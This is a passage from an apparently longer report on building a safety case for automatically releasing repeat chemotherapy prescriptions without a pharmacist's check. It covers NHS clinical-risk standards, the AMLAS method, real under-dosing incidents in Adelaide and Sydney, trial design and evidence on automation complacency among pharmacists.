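Before a hospital releases any SACT prescription without a pharmacist's check, it should be able to show that this is safe enough. Safety engineers do this by writing a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Because the use and setting matter, a hospital elsewhere can't rest its case for chemotherapy on evidence about laxatives at Mayo Clinic.

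The safety case starts with a claim, such as that automatically releasing a certain group of prescriptions does no more harm than having pharmacists check them. The team states the context in which the claim applies, including the hospital, drugs, patients and software version. It then lists the hazards, or ways the system could contribute to harm, and gives each one a control that makes it less likely or less serious. The team must also provide evidence that the controls work. Some risk always remains, and a named person with the power to refuse decides whether to accept it.

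A supplier's sensitivity figure is evidence, but a hospital can't tell from it alone which hazard it addresses or what happens to the errors the software misses. The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so someone outside the team should look for hazards they left out.

### The NHS standards

In England, two standards require this kind of work on clinical software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 covers the risks of installing and using the product. In practice, the manufacturer and the hospital each keep a hazard log, which lists hazards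 and their controls, and write a safety case report.

Both reports are necessary because the manufacturer and the hospital know different things. The manufacturer can show that its software applies a release rule correctly, but it can't know how long the hospital's laboratory takes to report a creatinine result, or whether nurses record side effects before or after the software runs. The manufacturer may also leave some hazards for the hospital to control, for example by telling it to keep the software's protocols up to date.

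The current versions date from 2018 and were still active in October 2026. Health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than having to comply. Changes in the law since July 2025 allow new standards of this kind to be binding, and since February 2026 they can bind IT suppliers too, but these two standards will keep their weaker status until NHS England revises them. Its consultation on this closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England acknowledges that the standards don't adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence. Its focus groups in 2025 also wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after installation.

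### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to automatically release repeat cycles of pembrolizumab, nivolumab and subcutaneous trastuzumab. All three are antibodies with standard fixed doses for adults, so a change in weight or kidney function doesn't make the old dose wrong, as it can with carboplatin.

Fixed rules decide whether a prescription qualifies, and a trained model then scores those that do. The software releases a prescription only if it passes every rule and scores below the cut-off. In outline, this invented safety case might look like this:

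| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing these prescriptions lets no more serious harm reach patients than the hospital's present check does |
| Context | Adults in one day unit, three fixed-dose regimens, cycle 3 onwards, a named version of the software and of each protocol |
| Hazards | The five in the next table |
| Controls | Exclusions, release rules, and a full pharmacist check at cycles 1 and 2 and every third cycle after that |
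| Evidence | A test on old prescriptions, shadow running, a limited release and a trial |
| Remaining risk | Changes in the patient that nobody recorded, and mistakes shared by every source the software uses |
| Acceptance | The medical director, advised by the chief pharmacist and the clinical safety officer, for twelve months |

With this pattern of full checks, the software can release cycles 3 and 4 but not cycle 5, so a pharmacist sees each patient's treatment again before a mistake has gone on for long.

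The exclusions remove the prescriptions for which an automatic check would be weakest or a mistake most dangerous:

- First cycles, because nobody has yet confirmed the diagnosis, the consent and the choice of regimen.
- Changed doses, because a person has to find out the reason.
- Trial drugs, because there are few past prescriptions to learn from and the trial's protocol may change.
- Children, whose doses change as they grow and who are too few to test the software on.
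- Injections into the fluid around the spine, because some cancer drugs, such as vincristine, are nearly always fatal by that route.
- Any prescription with a missing or out-of-date result.

The hospital then works through the hazards that the exclusions leave.

| Hazard | Control | How to test the control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stale blood results:** the software uses a liver test from before the last cycle | Block release unless every required result is newer than the last dose; recall the prescription if an abnormal result arrives later | Replay old prescriptions using only the results available at the time | The patient gets worse after the test |
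| **Wrong protocol:** the hospital's electronic copy has the wrong dose or interval | Two people compare it with a published national protocol; any edit suspends release | Plant errors in a test copy | Both sources contain the same mistake |
| **Outdated model:** a new test method or treatment guideline makes old patterns misleading | Give the model an expiry date; suspend release after such changes | Compare its scores with pharmacists' findings on recent prescriptions | A gradual change that takes months to show |
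| **System failure:** the laboratory link breaks and the software rereads old data | Stop all releases and send the prescriptions to pharmacists | Cut the link in a test system | A backlog of checks that day |
| **Unrecorded change:** a patient on pembrolizumab mentions breathlessness, a possible sign of lung inflammation, and nobody enters it | Require answers to set questions before release | Have a pharmacist talk to a sample of patients | Staff tick the boxes without asking |

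Automation complacency also belongs in the hazard log, since nurses and prescribers may check less carefully once they rely on the software.

Stopping all releases is safe during a system failure only if pharmacists have time for the extra checks. If the software normally releases 5,000 prescriptions a year, an outage returns about 20 to the pharmacists each working day. At the average time per check in the Japanese hospitals, these would take nearly an hour and a half a day. A hospital that has already cut staff because the software reduced their workload may not have that time.

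By the same numbers, releasing 5,000 prescriptions would save at most about 350 hours a year, and probably much less, since these are quick checks. The hospital would have to subtract the hours it spends maintaining the rules and the safety case.

### Assuring the model

The example contains a trained model, for which the NHS standards give little specific help. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is designed for this part of the work. It has six stages, which the hospital and its supplier could apply as follows:

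1. **Scoping.** Work out how a wrong score could lead to harm, and how much of the protection depends on the model. If a fixed rule already blocks old blood results, the model has less to do.
2. **Safety requirements.** Turn that responsibility into something testable. For example, the model must give a high score to at least 90% of the prescriptions that need a delay or a change of treatment, in each of the three regimens.
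3. **Data management.** Collect data that represent the patients and problems the model will meet, and check the labels.
4. **Model learning.** Build the model, record the choices and test it during development.
5. **Verification.** Test the finished model against the requirements, with data that played no part in building it.
6. **Deployment.** Connect it to the hospital's systems and test it again there.

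Each stage ends with a written argument that links its evidence to a claim, and these arguments together make up the safety case for the model. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a system that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence it generates. Producing similar documentation would be a lot of work for a prescription-scoring project that saves a few hundred hours.

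In the second stage, for the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to reach even a modest 90%, the test must include at least 35 prescriptions that need a change, and the model must catch them all. If one repeat-cycle prescription in 200 needs such a change, the hospital must carefully review about 7,000 prescriptions for each regimen.

AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train once on labelled examples, so it suits a gradient-boosting model better than a language model or one that keeps learning after installation. It covers only the model and starts from the safety requirements for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly state in the argument that they assume those requirements are correct. A team could therefore complete all six stages and still release wrong doses if the protocol is wrong.

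### When the same error affects many patients

This has happened without any trained model. In 2014, haematologists in Adelaide adopted new treatment protocols for acute myeloid leukaemia. According to the limbic, a news site for medical specialists, a typing error in one protocol called for cytarabine once a day instead of twice on days 1, 3 and 5 of consolidation, the treatment that follows remission, so patients got three infusions per course instead of six. The error affected ten patients, five at the Royal Adelaide Hospital and five at Flinders Medical Centre, according to the health minister's statement in the Parliament of South Australia's *Chemotherapy Treatment Error* (2016).

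Someone emailed a correction almost at once, but the wrong dose stayed in use for seven months until hospital pharmacists questioned it, the limbic reported from the inquest into four of the deaths. A pharmacist at the Royal Adelaide raised the error, and a doctor confirmed it and had the protocol amended. Clinicians at Flinders still missed the group email about the amendment. The email did little to highlight the mistake, the limbic reports. The official inquiry also found a similar typing error in a second protocol, according to InDaily's *Inquiry finds multiple failures in SA chemo bungle* (2015).

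At St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, the error came from a medical oncologist's habit of prescribing a flat 100 mg of carboplatin. The oncologist prescribed this dose to 129 patients between 2006 and 2015, most of them with head and neck cancer, according to the limbic's account of a parliamentary report. Earlier counts were lower. The New Daily's *St Vincent's cancer under-dosing occurring for years* (2016) gave more than 70 patients since 2012, and NSW Health's *St Vincent's Chemotherapy Final Report* (2016), the minister's announcement of the official inquiry's findings, gave 103.

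The usual dose was 200 to 300 mg, according to The New Daily, so these patients' flat dose of 100 mg was between a third and a half of the usual amount. A flat dose also doesn't account for kidney function. By the Calvert formula, 100 mg gives an AUC of 1 at a filtration rate of 75 mL/min and about 1.4 at 45 mL/min.

Staff told the interim inquiry that people had raised the flat dose with the doctor many times from at least 2005, but the final inquiry found that clinical staff had failed to recognise and report it. The hospital acted only in 2015, after a radiation oncologist noticed that more head and neck cancers were coming back.

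An anomaly detector trained on St Vincent's past prescriptions would probably have classed the 100 mg dose as normal. The Kyushu method described earlier allows about 1% of past prescriptions to count as abnormal. If the hospital had 5,000 past carboplatin prescriptions, about 50 could count as abnormal. But the 129 patients must have had at least 129 flat doses, so most of those would count as normal, and so would a new 100 mg prescription. A model that also used the prescriber's identity would learn the pattern sooner, because 100 mg was this doctor's usual dose.

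A model trained only on the changes that doctors accepted would also learn to pass the flat dose, because this doctor kept it when people queried it.

The Adelaide error would have got through in a different way. Ten patients are too few to shift a model's baseline, and a model trained on earlier years might well have flagged the single daily infusion. But a fixed rule would have passed the prescription because it matched the hospital's protocol, and a pharmacist who checked the protocol after the model's alert would have found the same match.

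A rule that releases unchanged repeat cycles is especially likely to miss such errors. A patient's third flat dose of 100 mg matches the second, and a cytarabine course with the wrong schedule matches the course before it. The rule could keep releasing the same mistake until treatment ends.

Comparing prescriptions with a source that doesn't contain the same mistake can help catch it. Software can recalculate each carboplatin dose from the filtration rate and the protocol's target AUC, regardless of which doses are usual. It can also compare the hospital's electronic protocols with a national library, and each doctor's average doses with those of colleagues elsewhere. In Adelaide, the deputy coroner called for hospitals to use uniform protocols. This would make such comparisons easier, but a mistake in a shared protocol would reach more patients.

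People missed both mistakes before software could have missed them. After the Adelaide incident, the Medical Board of Australia's *Update on the investigations into chemotherapy under dosing in South Australia* (2017) reported on completed cases against four doctors and five pharmacists. But a pharmacist's question also led to the correction in Adelaide. A pharmacist who notices a wrong protocol while checking one patient's prescription can protect every later patient, and a hospital loses some of that benefit when it stops checking repeat cycles.

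### Safe compared with what?

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for the standard of acceptable risk: the performance of an existing system, published safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting well. The example claim uses the existing pharmacist check as its standard. Supporters and opponents of automatic release often have other comparisons in mind.

Judged against a perfect check, automatic release fails if it misses any serious error. The pharmacist also fails, missing 75 of the 500 serious errors in the imaginary year described earlier. This standard makes the remaining harm clear, but it can't help a hospital choose between two imperfect arrangements.

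Comparing automatic release with the current pharmacist check is fairer, and it gives the condition stated earlier for doing no worse. Applying that condition requires a good estimate of what share of serious errors the pharmacists catch. A team that assumes its pharmacists catch 70% will approve some software that it would reject if it knew they caught 90%.

Supporters may reply that staff shortages have already weakened the present check. This is a strong argument where it is true, as in the earlier example of a hospital that can check only half its prescriptions. But hospitals need to measure the effects of the shortage too, because a short-staffed pharmacy may skip checks, rush them or make patients wait, and automatic release has different benefits in each case. If pharmacists still check everything but treatment starts late, the hospital should credit the software with shorter waits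 and count any extra missed errors against it.

If managers justify automatic release by pointing to three vacant posts, then leave those posts vacant because the software is running, the weaker check becomes the permanent standard. The safety case should therefore state the staffing level it assumes and require a new decision on automatic release when that level changes. The best comparison for automatic release is probably the best check the hospital could run with the staff it can realistically get. That might mean reordering the queue or training technicians, and in either case a person would still look at every prescription.

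### Evidence in four stages

The team should collect evidence in an order that exposes patients to risk only after the cheaper tests have succeeded.

The team first tests the software on several years of old prescriptions and compares the results with what pharmacists and later reviewers found. For this test, the team has to rebuild each record as it stood at the moment of release. If a creatinine result arrived two hours after the prescription and the test includes it, the software will seem to catch an error that it would have released in practice. The team should also plant known mistakes, such as a cytarabine protocol with half the infusions, because a few years of records may contain no examples of them. A poor result at this stage should stop the project, but a good one can't show how the software will perform on live data.

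In shadow running, the software receives live prescriptions and logs which ones it would have released, while pharmacists check everything without seeing its output. This reveals late results, broken links and blank fields. A second pharmacist should carefully review the prescriptions the software would have released, and talk to the nurse and the patient about some of them, to find errors that both the software and the first pharmacist missed.

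If the second pharmacist reviews 3,000 prescriptions that would have been released automatically and finds no serious errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the serious error rate is still one in 1,000. At 5,000 eligible prescriptions a year, that review takes about seven months. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 prescriptions with no serious errors, or six years. These figures assume that errors occur independently. In the example, the 3,000 prescriptions come from three protocols, so they provide only three independent tests of whether the hospital's protocols are correct.

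A limited release comes next. At first, the pharmacy can prepare the drug without verification, and a pharmacist can check the prescription before the drug goes to the ward. This saves no pharmacist time and may waste expensive drugs, but it lets the hospital try the new route while a pharmacist can still stop a mistake. The hospital then drops this check for a small number of patients.

Before automatic release starts, the team writes a stop rule for when it must end. The hospital might stop after one potentially fatal error or three other serious ones in the first 1,000 releases. It should also stop for events that could cause errors, such as a failed laboratory link or an unexplained jump in the share of prescriptions released.

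Such a rule is likely to catch a high rate of serious errors but can miss a lower one. If five in every 1,000 releases contained a serious error, the count would have an 88% chance of reaching three within the first 1,000. At two in every 1,000, the rate in the low-risk group of the imaginary year, the chance falls to 32%. So a small rollout that ends without triggering the rule does not show that the system is as safe as the pharmacist's check. Both percentages assume that someone finds every error, which depends on how the hospital monitors released prescriptions.

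### A trial of fewer human checks

A hospital would need a non-inferiority trial to find out whether automatic release is as safe as the present check. Such a trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, provides a good model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) describes the MASAI trial, which used software to decide whether each mammogram needed two readings or only one. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

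The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 were in the software group and 52,872 had the standard two readings, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

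There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other group, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. To succeed, the trial had to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, since the upper limit was below 1.20. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the upper limit would have been about 1.35 and the trial would have failed, even with more than 100,000 women.

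The interval also shows that ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence when it reports that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That figure comes from the 0.88 estimate, but the interval also includes an 18% increase. The trial's evidence of better detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with the software and 260 without it. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused illness, but the software group clearly had fewer readings without poorer detection.

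MASAI compared the software with ordinary screening, which missed about a quarter of cancers, and measured an outcome that matters to patients. A trial of automatic prescription release should also make a comparison with ordinary practice and measure such an outcome. AJMC (2026) quotes the lead author as saying that the results could justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists. Easing the pressure on staff is also the main argument for automatic release in pharmacies.

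But every woman in the trial still had at least one radiologist read her mammogram. Going from two readers to one is a smaller step than going from one pharmacist to none. The closest pharmacy equivalent would be a shorter check by one person. The software also gave radiologists extra help, so we can't tell from the trial what sorting alone would have done.

The two tasks also differ, because a radiologist looks for cancer in the image, while a pharmacist may need a fact that nobody has entered anywhere. The trial could count the failures in both groups because a missed cancer is often discovered when the woman develops symptoms, but a missed prescribing error may never be discovered. Patients who get half a dose of chemotherapy may relapse, but so do many who get the full dose, which is partly why the flat doses in Sydney continued for so long. A prescription trial would therefore need independent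 pharmacists to review the prescriptions in both groups afterwards, without knowing which ones the software had released.

Errors in shared protocols make the trial harder still to design. If a trial assigns individual patients at random, a pharmacist who finds a protocol error in the checked group will have it corrected for the released group too. The released group then benefits from a check that would not happen if the hospital released everyone's prescriptions. Assigning whole hospitals at random would avoid this but require more patients.

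Even a trial that randomized individual patients would have to be very large if its margin were as strict as MASAI's. In the imaginary year, pharmacists checking low-risk prescriptions miss serious errors in about 3 of every 10,000. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in that rate, the trial would need roughly 1.6 million prescriptions in each group, assuming the two methods are equally safe.

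With a fixed margin of 5 extra serious errors per 10,000 prescriptions, the trial would need only about 19,000 prescriptions in each group. Eight hospitals with 5,000 eligible prescriptions a year each could finish it in a year. They would easily detect the increase from 3 to 20 serious errors per 10,000 that unchecked release causes in the imaginary year. But automatic release could meet this margin and still raise the rate of serious errors to more than two and a half times the present one, and the hospitals would have to justify that risk to patients before starting.

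## Why staff stop scrutinising low-risk prescriptions

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that pharmacists catch 85% of the serious errors in any prescription they check. That figure is probably too high for the low-risk group. Pharmacists may well check a prescription less carefully when they know that software has rated it low-risk and they have found nothing serious in the last few hundred like it.

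Staff may check low-risk prescriptions less carefully because they trust the label, have stopped expecting errors after rarely finding any, are short of time or are out of practice. Prescribers and nurses may also take less care because they believe a pharmacist still checks everything. Researchers have tested some of these effects, but none of the experiments described here used SACT prescriptions.

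### When errors are rare

In the imaginary year described earlier, serious errors occur in 1.8% of high-risk prescriptions and 0.2% of low-risk ones. A pharmacist who checks 60 low-risk prescriptions a day and catches 85% of the errors will find a serious error about every ten working days. Before the software sorted prescriptions by risk, the same pharmacist would have found one every two days.

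Psychologists study this problem with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who expect to find nothing tend to give up sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

It is partly reasonable for pharmacists to want stronger evidence before querying a low-risk prescription. Suppose an unusual detail is 50 times as common in prescriptions with a serious error as in correct ones. A prescription with that detail has about a 48% chance of being wrong in the high-risk group, but only 9% in the low-risk group. A pharmacist who has learned from experience how often such details matter will query fewer of them in the low-risk group, and so will miss a larger share of the errors there. This can happen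 even if the pharmacist is conscientious and doesn't particularly trust the software. A more accurate score strengthens this effect, because it makes errors in the low-risk group even rarer.

It is unclear how much the rarity of errors affects clinical verification, since much of the work is calculating and looking things up. A pharmacist who recalculates a carboplatin dose from the latest creatinine result will get the same answer however rare errors are. The effect is probably greatest for checks that pharmacists make at a glance, such as whether a familiar regimen looks complete. Low-risk prescriptions may also contain many minor problems. Pharmacists intervened in 29% of the low-scoring prescriptions in the French test. But finding minor problems, such as missing dates, may not keep pharmacists alert to wrong doses.

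Attention also tends to fade during long, repetitive work. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, list three explanations from earlier research: people have too much information to process, are bored because the task has too little to hold their attention, or are tired. A queue of only low-risk prescriptions seems especially likely to cause boredom.

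### Trusting the label

Automation complacency occurs when people check less because they expect a machine to have found the problems. Many researchers use a broader term, automation bias, which also covers following a machine's wrong advice.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) looked for both in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every case included one drug that was clearly wrong for the patient, which the student was meant to spot. Three cases had no checking software, three had software that gave an alert about the wrong drug, and three had software that missed it and gave a false alert about a safe one. The students knew the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could open a drug reference at any time.

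The students missed the problem in 49.1% of cases without software, 8.3% of cases with a correct alert and 77.8% of cases where the software failed to flag it. They left out the safe drug in 64.3% of cases with a false alert. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference.

The 77.8% may overstate the effect of a missing alert, because some students may have mistaken the false alert for the problem they were looking for and stopped looking. A low-risk prescription might have no alerts to mislead staff in this way. But a low-risk label may reassure people more than the absence of an alert does.

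Students may rely more on software than pharmacists do because they know less about drugs, but qualified staff also follow wrong advice from software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation.

The software in Lyell and colleagues' experiment could still do much more good than harm. At the rates they found, students would miss fewer problems with it than without it as long as it flagged more than about 41% of problems. If it flagged 90%, they would miss about 15% of all problems instead of 49%. But every error in the low-risk group is, by definition, one that the software failed to flag, so only the 77.8% miss rate for unflagged problems applies there.

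As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose pharmacists' detection rate in the low-risk group fell by the same proportion as the students' did when the software missed the problem. It would drop from 85% to 37%. In the imaginary year, pharmacists would miss 31 or 32 of the 50 serious errors in that group instead of 7 or 8, but they would still stop 18 or 19.

### Experiments with pharmacists

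In two experiments at the University of Michigan, licensed pharmacists compared a photograph of pills in a bottle with a reference picture and decided whether they matched. This checks that the pharmacy has supplied the right product. In clinical verification, pharmacists check whether the prescription is right for the patient, so the results are only weak evidence about that task.

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists each check 200 bottles, 100 with help from image-recognition software and 100 without. Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, got opaque help, which showed only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the software's confidence. In each set of 100 bottles, 24 contained the wrong pills.

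The software normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy to 79% so that each pharmacist would see enough mistakes. It wrongly advised rejecting 16 of the 76 correctly filled bottles and accepting two of the 24 incorrectly filled ones. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. Pharmacists working without help received no advice, so the figures in that column vary only with whether the bottle was filled correctly.

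| Pills and advice | No help | Opaque help | Help showing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, advice to reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, advice to accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, advice to accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, advice to reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row is the closest to an error in the low-risk group, because the software has wrongly reassured the pharmacist. It also has the least data. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the percentages represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. Lester and colleagues describe the uncertainty display as a safeguard against bad advice to accept, but a difference of two decisions could easily be due to chance. The 76.7% is also too imprecise to show that opaque help made pharmacists less accurate than they were on their own, since the true rate could be from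 about 58% to 90%.

The evidence that false alarms mislead people is much stronger, because it comes from 240 decisions in each group. When opaque software advised rejecting a correct bottle, pharmacists rejected it nearly one time in five, compared with about one in 19 without help. In a pharmacy, such an error would usually lead to an unnecessary second check rather than harm to a patient.

Wrong pills were also about 120 times as common in this trial as serious errors are in the low-risk group of the imaginary year. The pharmacists had good reason to stay alert, so the trial can't show how well people check when they rarely find an error.

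Tsai and colleagues used webcams to track the same pharmacists' eyes. When the screen showed help, between 19% and 26% of the pharmacists' looks were at the help. They still paid attention to the pills, looking at the photograph of the bottle about 4.3 times per task with opaque help and 4.4 times without, for a median of 0.80 seconds in both cases.

So staff may be complacent even when they look at the right information. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people viewed all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A hospital that logs whether its pharmacists opened the blood results can tell that they had the chance to notice a problem, but not whether they thought about the results.

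The pharmacists looked at the bottle for longer when the software's advice was wrong, a median of 1.30 seconds compared with 0.81 when it was right. However, 16 of the 18 pieces of wrong advice were false alarms, so this difference is weak evidence that pharmacists would notice when software fails to flag an error.

In a follow-up, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (September 2026), Kim, Rowell and colleagues studied when the software's advice should appear. Fifty pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with advice on the screen from the start, 100 with advice that appeared only if it contradicted their decision, and 100 without advice. After each bottle in the two conditions with advice, they learned whether they and the software had been right, and rated their trust in the software from 0 to 100.

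Trust typically rose by about 2 points after correct advice and fell by 10 to 18 after wrong advice, depending on the kind of mistake and when the advice appeared. Kim and colleagues report that trust fell most when the software wrongly challenged a correct decision. However, the number of observations they list for each kind of mistake doesn't fit the design they describe, so it is uncertain whether false alarms or missed errors reduced trust more. The study recorded how much pharmacists said they trusted the software but did not measure how accurately they checked.

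Pharmacists in the experiment found out at once when the software was wrong, but in a hospital, if the software and the pharmacist both miss an error in a prescription scored as low-risk, often nobody finds out. Every prescription with no reported problem then looks like another success for the software, so pharmacists' trust can keep growing whether or not the software is accurate.

### Busy shifts and lost practice

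Pharmacists who are short of time may miss errors even if they don't trust the software. Gorbach and colleagues compared reported errors with workload among 50 pharmacists at a large medical centre in Houston. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015), they found that errors increased with the number of orders each pharmacist verified per shift, and that the risk was highest above 400 orders.

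The study covered about 1.9 million orders of all kinds over a year but included only 92 errors, one in about 20,500 orders. The errors came from voluntary reports, so the pharmacists probably missed many more. Busy shifts may also differ from quieter ones in ways other than workload. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, an abstract that gives the same counts, reports that the error rate also varied with the type of shift, type of day and number of pharmacists on duty.

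The threshold of 400 orders can't apply to SACT, because at the average time in the Japanese hospitals a pharmacist could check only about 113 cancer prescriptions in an eight-hour shift. But time pressure probably has a similar effect. In a queue sorted by risk, pharmacists reach the low-risk prescriptions last, when they have the least time and are most tired.

Loss of skill would take longer to appear. If software does the calculations, pharmacists get less practice at noticing when a dose looks wrong. If it releases the routine prescriptions, trainees see fewer ordinary cases and may find it harder to learn what is normal. None of the experiments described here could measure loss of skill, because each tested people over a short period. The pill-matching trial took about an hour.

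Some evidence suggests that experience affects which errors people find. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested people who review radiotherapy plans produced by software. Without a checklist, half of the physicists noticed when a plan failed to cover the target as the prescription intended, but none of the less experienced residents did. Beginners may therefore lack this skill, but the result doesn't show that experts lose it when they stop using it.

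A hospital needs these skills most when the software fails. In the earlier safety-case example, an outage sent about 20 prescriptions a day back to the pharmacists. Staff who had not checked repeat cycles for two years would have to resume checking them that morning, with no time to practise.

### When others think a pharmacist has checked

The number of errors in the imaginary year depends partly on how carefully doctors prescribe. A doctor who expects a pharmacist to verify every dose may not recheck the creatinine result before signing. If the hospital starts releasing low-risk prescriptions automatically without the doctor realising, the doctor may keep relying on a check that no longer happens.

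Nurses could also wrongly assume that a pharmacist has checked a prescription, because the label on the bag will look the same whether a pharmacist verified the prescription or the software released it. For example, a nurse who sees that a patient has become breathless on pembrolizumab may assume that a pharmacist has considered whether treatment should go ahead.

The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment were prescribing, so their results give some reason to expect doctors to rely on software in this way. But doctors might take more care if they know that no pharmacist will see the prescription. Either way, the hospital should tell them when that is the case. The prescribing screen and the nurse's record could show "released by software, no pharmacist check" and avoid the word "verified", which staff already associate with a check by a person.

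### Is a skimmed check better than none?

Some supporters of automatic release argue that low-risk prescriptions already get little real human checking. Staff who face a long queue of correct prescriptions skim them, and everyone else works as though they had been checked properly. They conclude that it would be safer to admit that nobody is really checking these prescriptions and spend the time on higher-risk ones.

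There is some evidence that staff stop scrutinising low-risk prescriptions. At Mayo Clinic, half of the checks on common drugs took 10 seconds or less. In the Japanese hospitals, cancer pharmacists normally covered about 12 of the 19 recommended items. Cancer doctors also review one another's radiotherapy plans at weekly meetings called chart rounds. *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020) argues that these meetings often fail to stop errors and that many doctors consider them a waste of time. At one hospital, doctors reviewed about 48 cases in an hour, or 75 seconds each.

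Dropping the check on low-risk prescriptions is easier to make up for if pharmacists were only skimming them. If skimming catches only 25% of the low-risk errors in the imaginary year, pharmacists would have to raise their detection rate in the high-risk group by about 2.8 percentage points, instead of 9.4, to catch as many errors overall without the check.

But dropping a check that pharmacists already skim saves little time. If they now spend 30 seconds on each low-risk prescription, automatic release saves about 208 hours a year, far less than the 1,760 hours estimated earlier for full checks. That gives them only 30 more seconds for each high-risk prescription, which might be enough to notice an old blood result but might make no difference.

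The strongest argument for automatic release is that it makes clear when nobody has checked a prescription, so doctors, nurses and managers can take more care themselves and ask for better safeguards. A hospital can get some of that benefit without automatic release by measuring how well its pharmacists check low-risk prescriptions and telling staff the result. Until it has measured this, it can't assume that its pharmacists skim SACT prescriptions just because other pharmacists skim prescriptions for laxatives.

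### Hiding the score

If a pharmacist doesn't know the score, it can't influence the check. The software could reveal the score after the pharmacist has decided, and prompt a second look if the pharmacist has approved a prescription rated high-risk. The Montreal experiment described earlier supports hiding the score at first, since pharmacists there changed their ratings after seeing the network's output.

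Other research on the timing of advice is mixed. Kim and colleagues describe one study in which doctors diagnosed patients more accurately when advice came after their own first judgement. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the software's reading of an X-ray first, and they rarely changed their minds when it came later.

Hiding the score only works if the pharmacist can't guess it. In a queue sorted by risk, a prescription's position reveals its score, so the pharmacy would have to mix high-risk and low-risk prescriptions in random order. Mixing would also keep errors as common as they were before sorting, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. But pharmacists would have to check every prescription fully, so the score would save no time. Hiding it makes most sense during shadow running, or for prescriptions that will get a full check anyway.

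### Showing reasons and uncertainty

An uncertainty display should in theory help pharmacists judge when to trust software and when to check more carefully. The pill-matching trial supports this only weakly, with a difference of two decisions. The display also raised pharmacists' overall trust in the software, which could worsen complacency about low-risk prescriptions.

It is also unclear whether the uncertainty display makes the work easier. Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists who used it usually decided faster. Tsai and colleagues analysed eye-tracking data from the same trial and found that these pharmacists looked longer at the bottle. They concluded that the simpler opaque display may be better.

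For SACT, confidence may also be the wrong thing to show. Software that uses last month's creatinine can report very high confidence that 500 mg of carboplatin is normal. Displaying the information behind the score, for example "creatinine from 26 days ago, no side effects recorded", would be more useful because a pharmacist could see that the software had not taken a recent change into account. This seems likely to help when information is missing or outdated, but none of the experiments tested it.

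### Changing who checks

Rotating staff between tasks could limit boredom and keep people in practice, though there is little direct evidence that it does. A pharmacist might spend an hour on low-risk prescriptions, then switch to high-risk ones or talk to patients. The chart-round study described below offers some support for short sessions, because doctors found more of the inserted errors in the first half hour than in the second.

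The pharmacy could also have different pharmacists check each patient's successive cycles. Li, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *A digital physician peer to automatically detect erroneous prescriptions in radiotherapy*, asked three experienced radiation oncologists to judge 47 treatments, 17 of which were abnormal. At least one oncologist was wrong about 24 treatments, but all three were wrong about only five. A second person may therefore catch what the first one missed. However, a pharmacist who knows a patient may notice a change that a newcomer would not.

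### Requiring an active finding

A pharmacist can approve a prescription with one click after checking very little. The software could instead require the pharmacist to enter details they can only know by checking. For carboplatin, these might be the date of the latest creatinine result, the filtration rate and the recalculated dose. If the prescription said 500 mg, a pharmacist who entered a filtration rate of 45 mL/min and got a dose of 350 mg would see the error.

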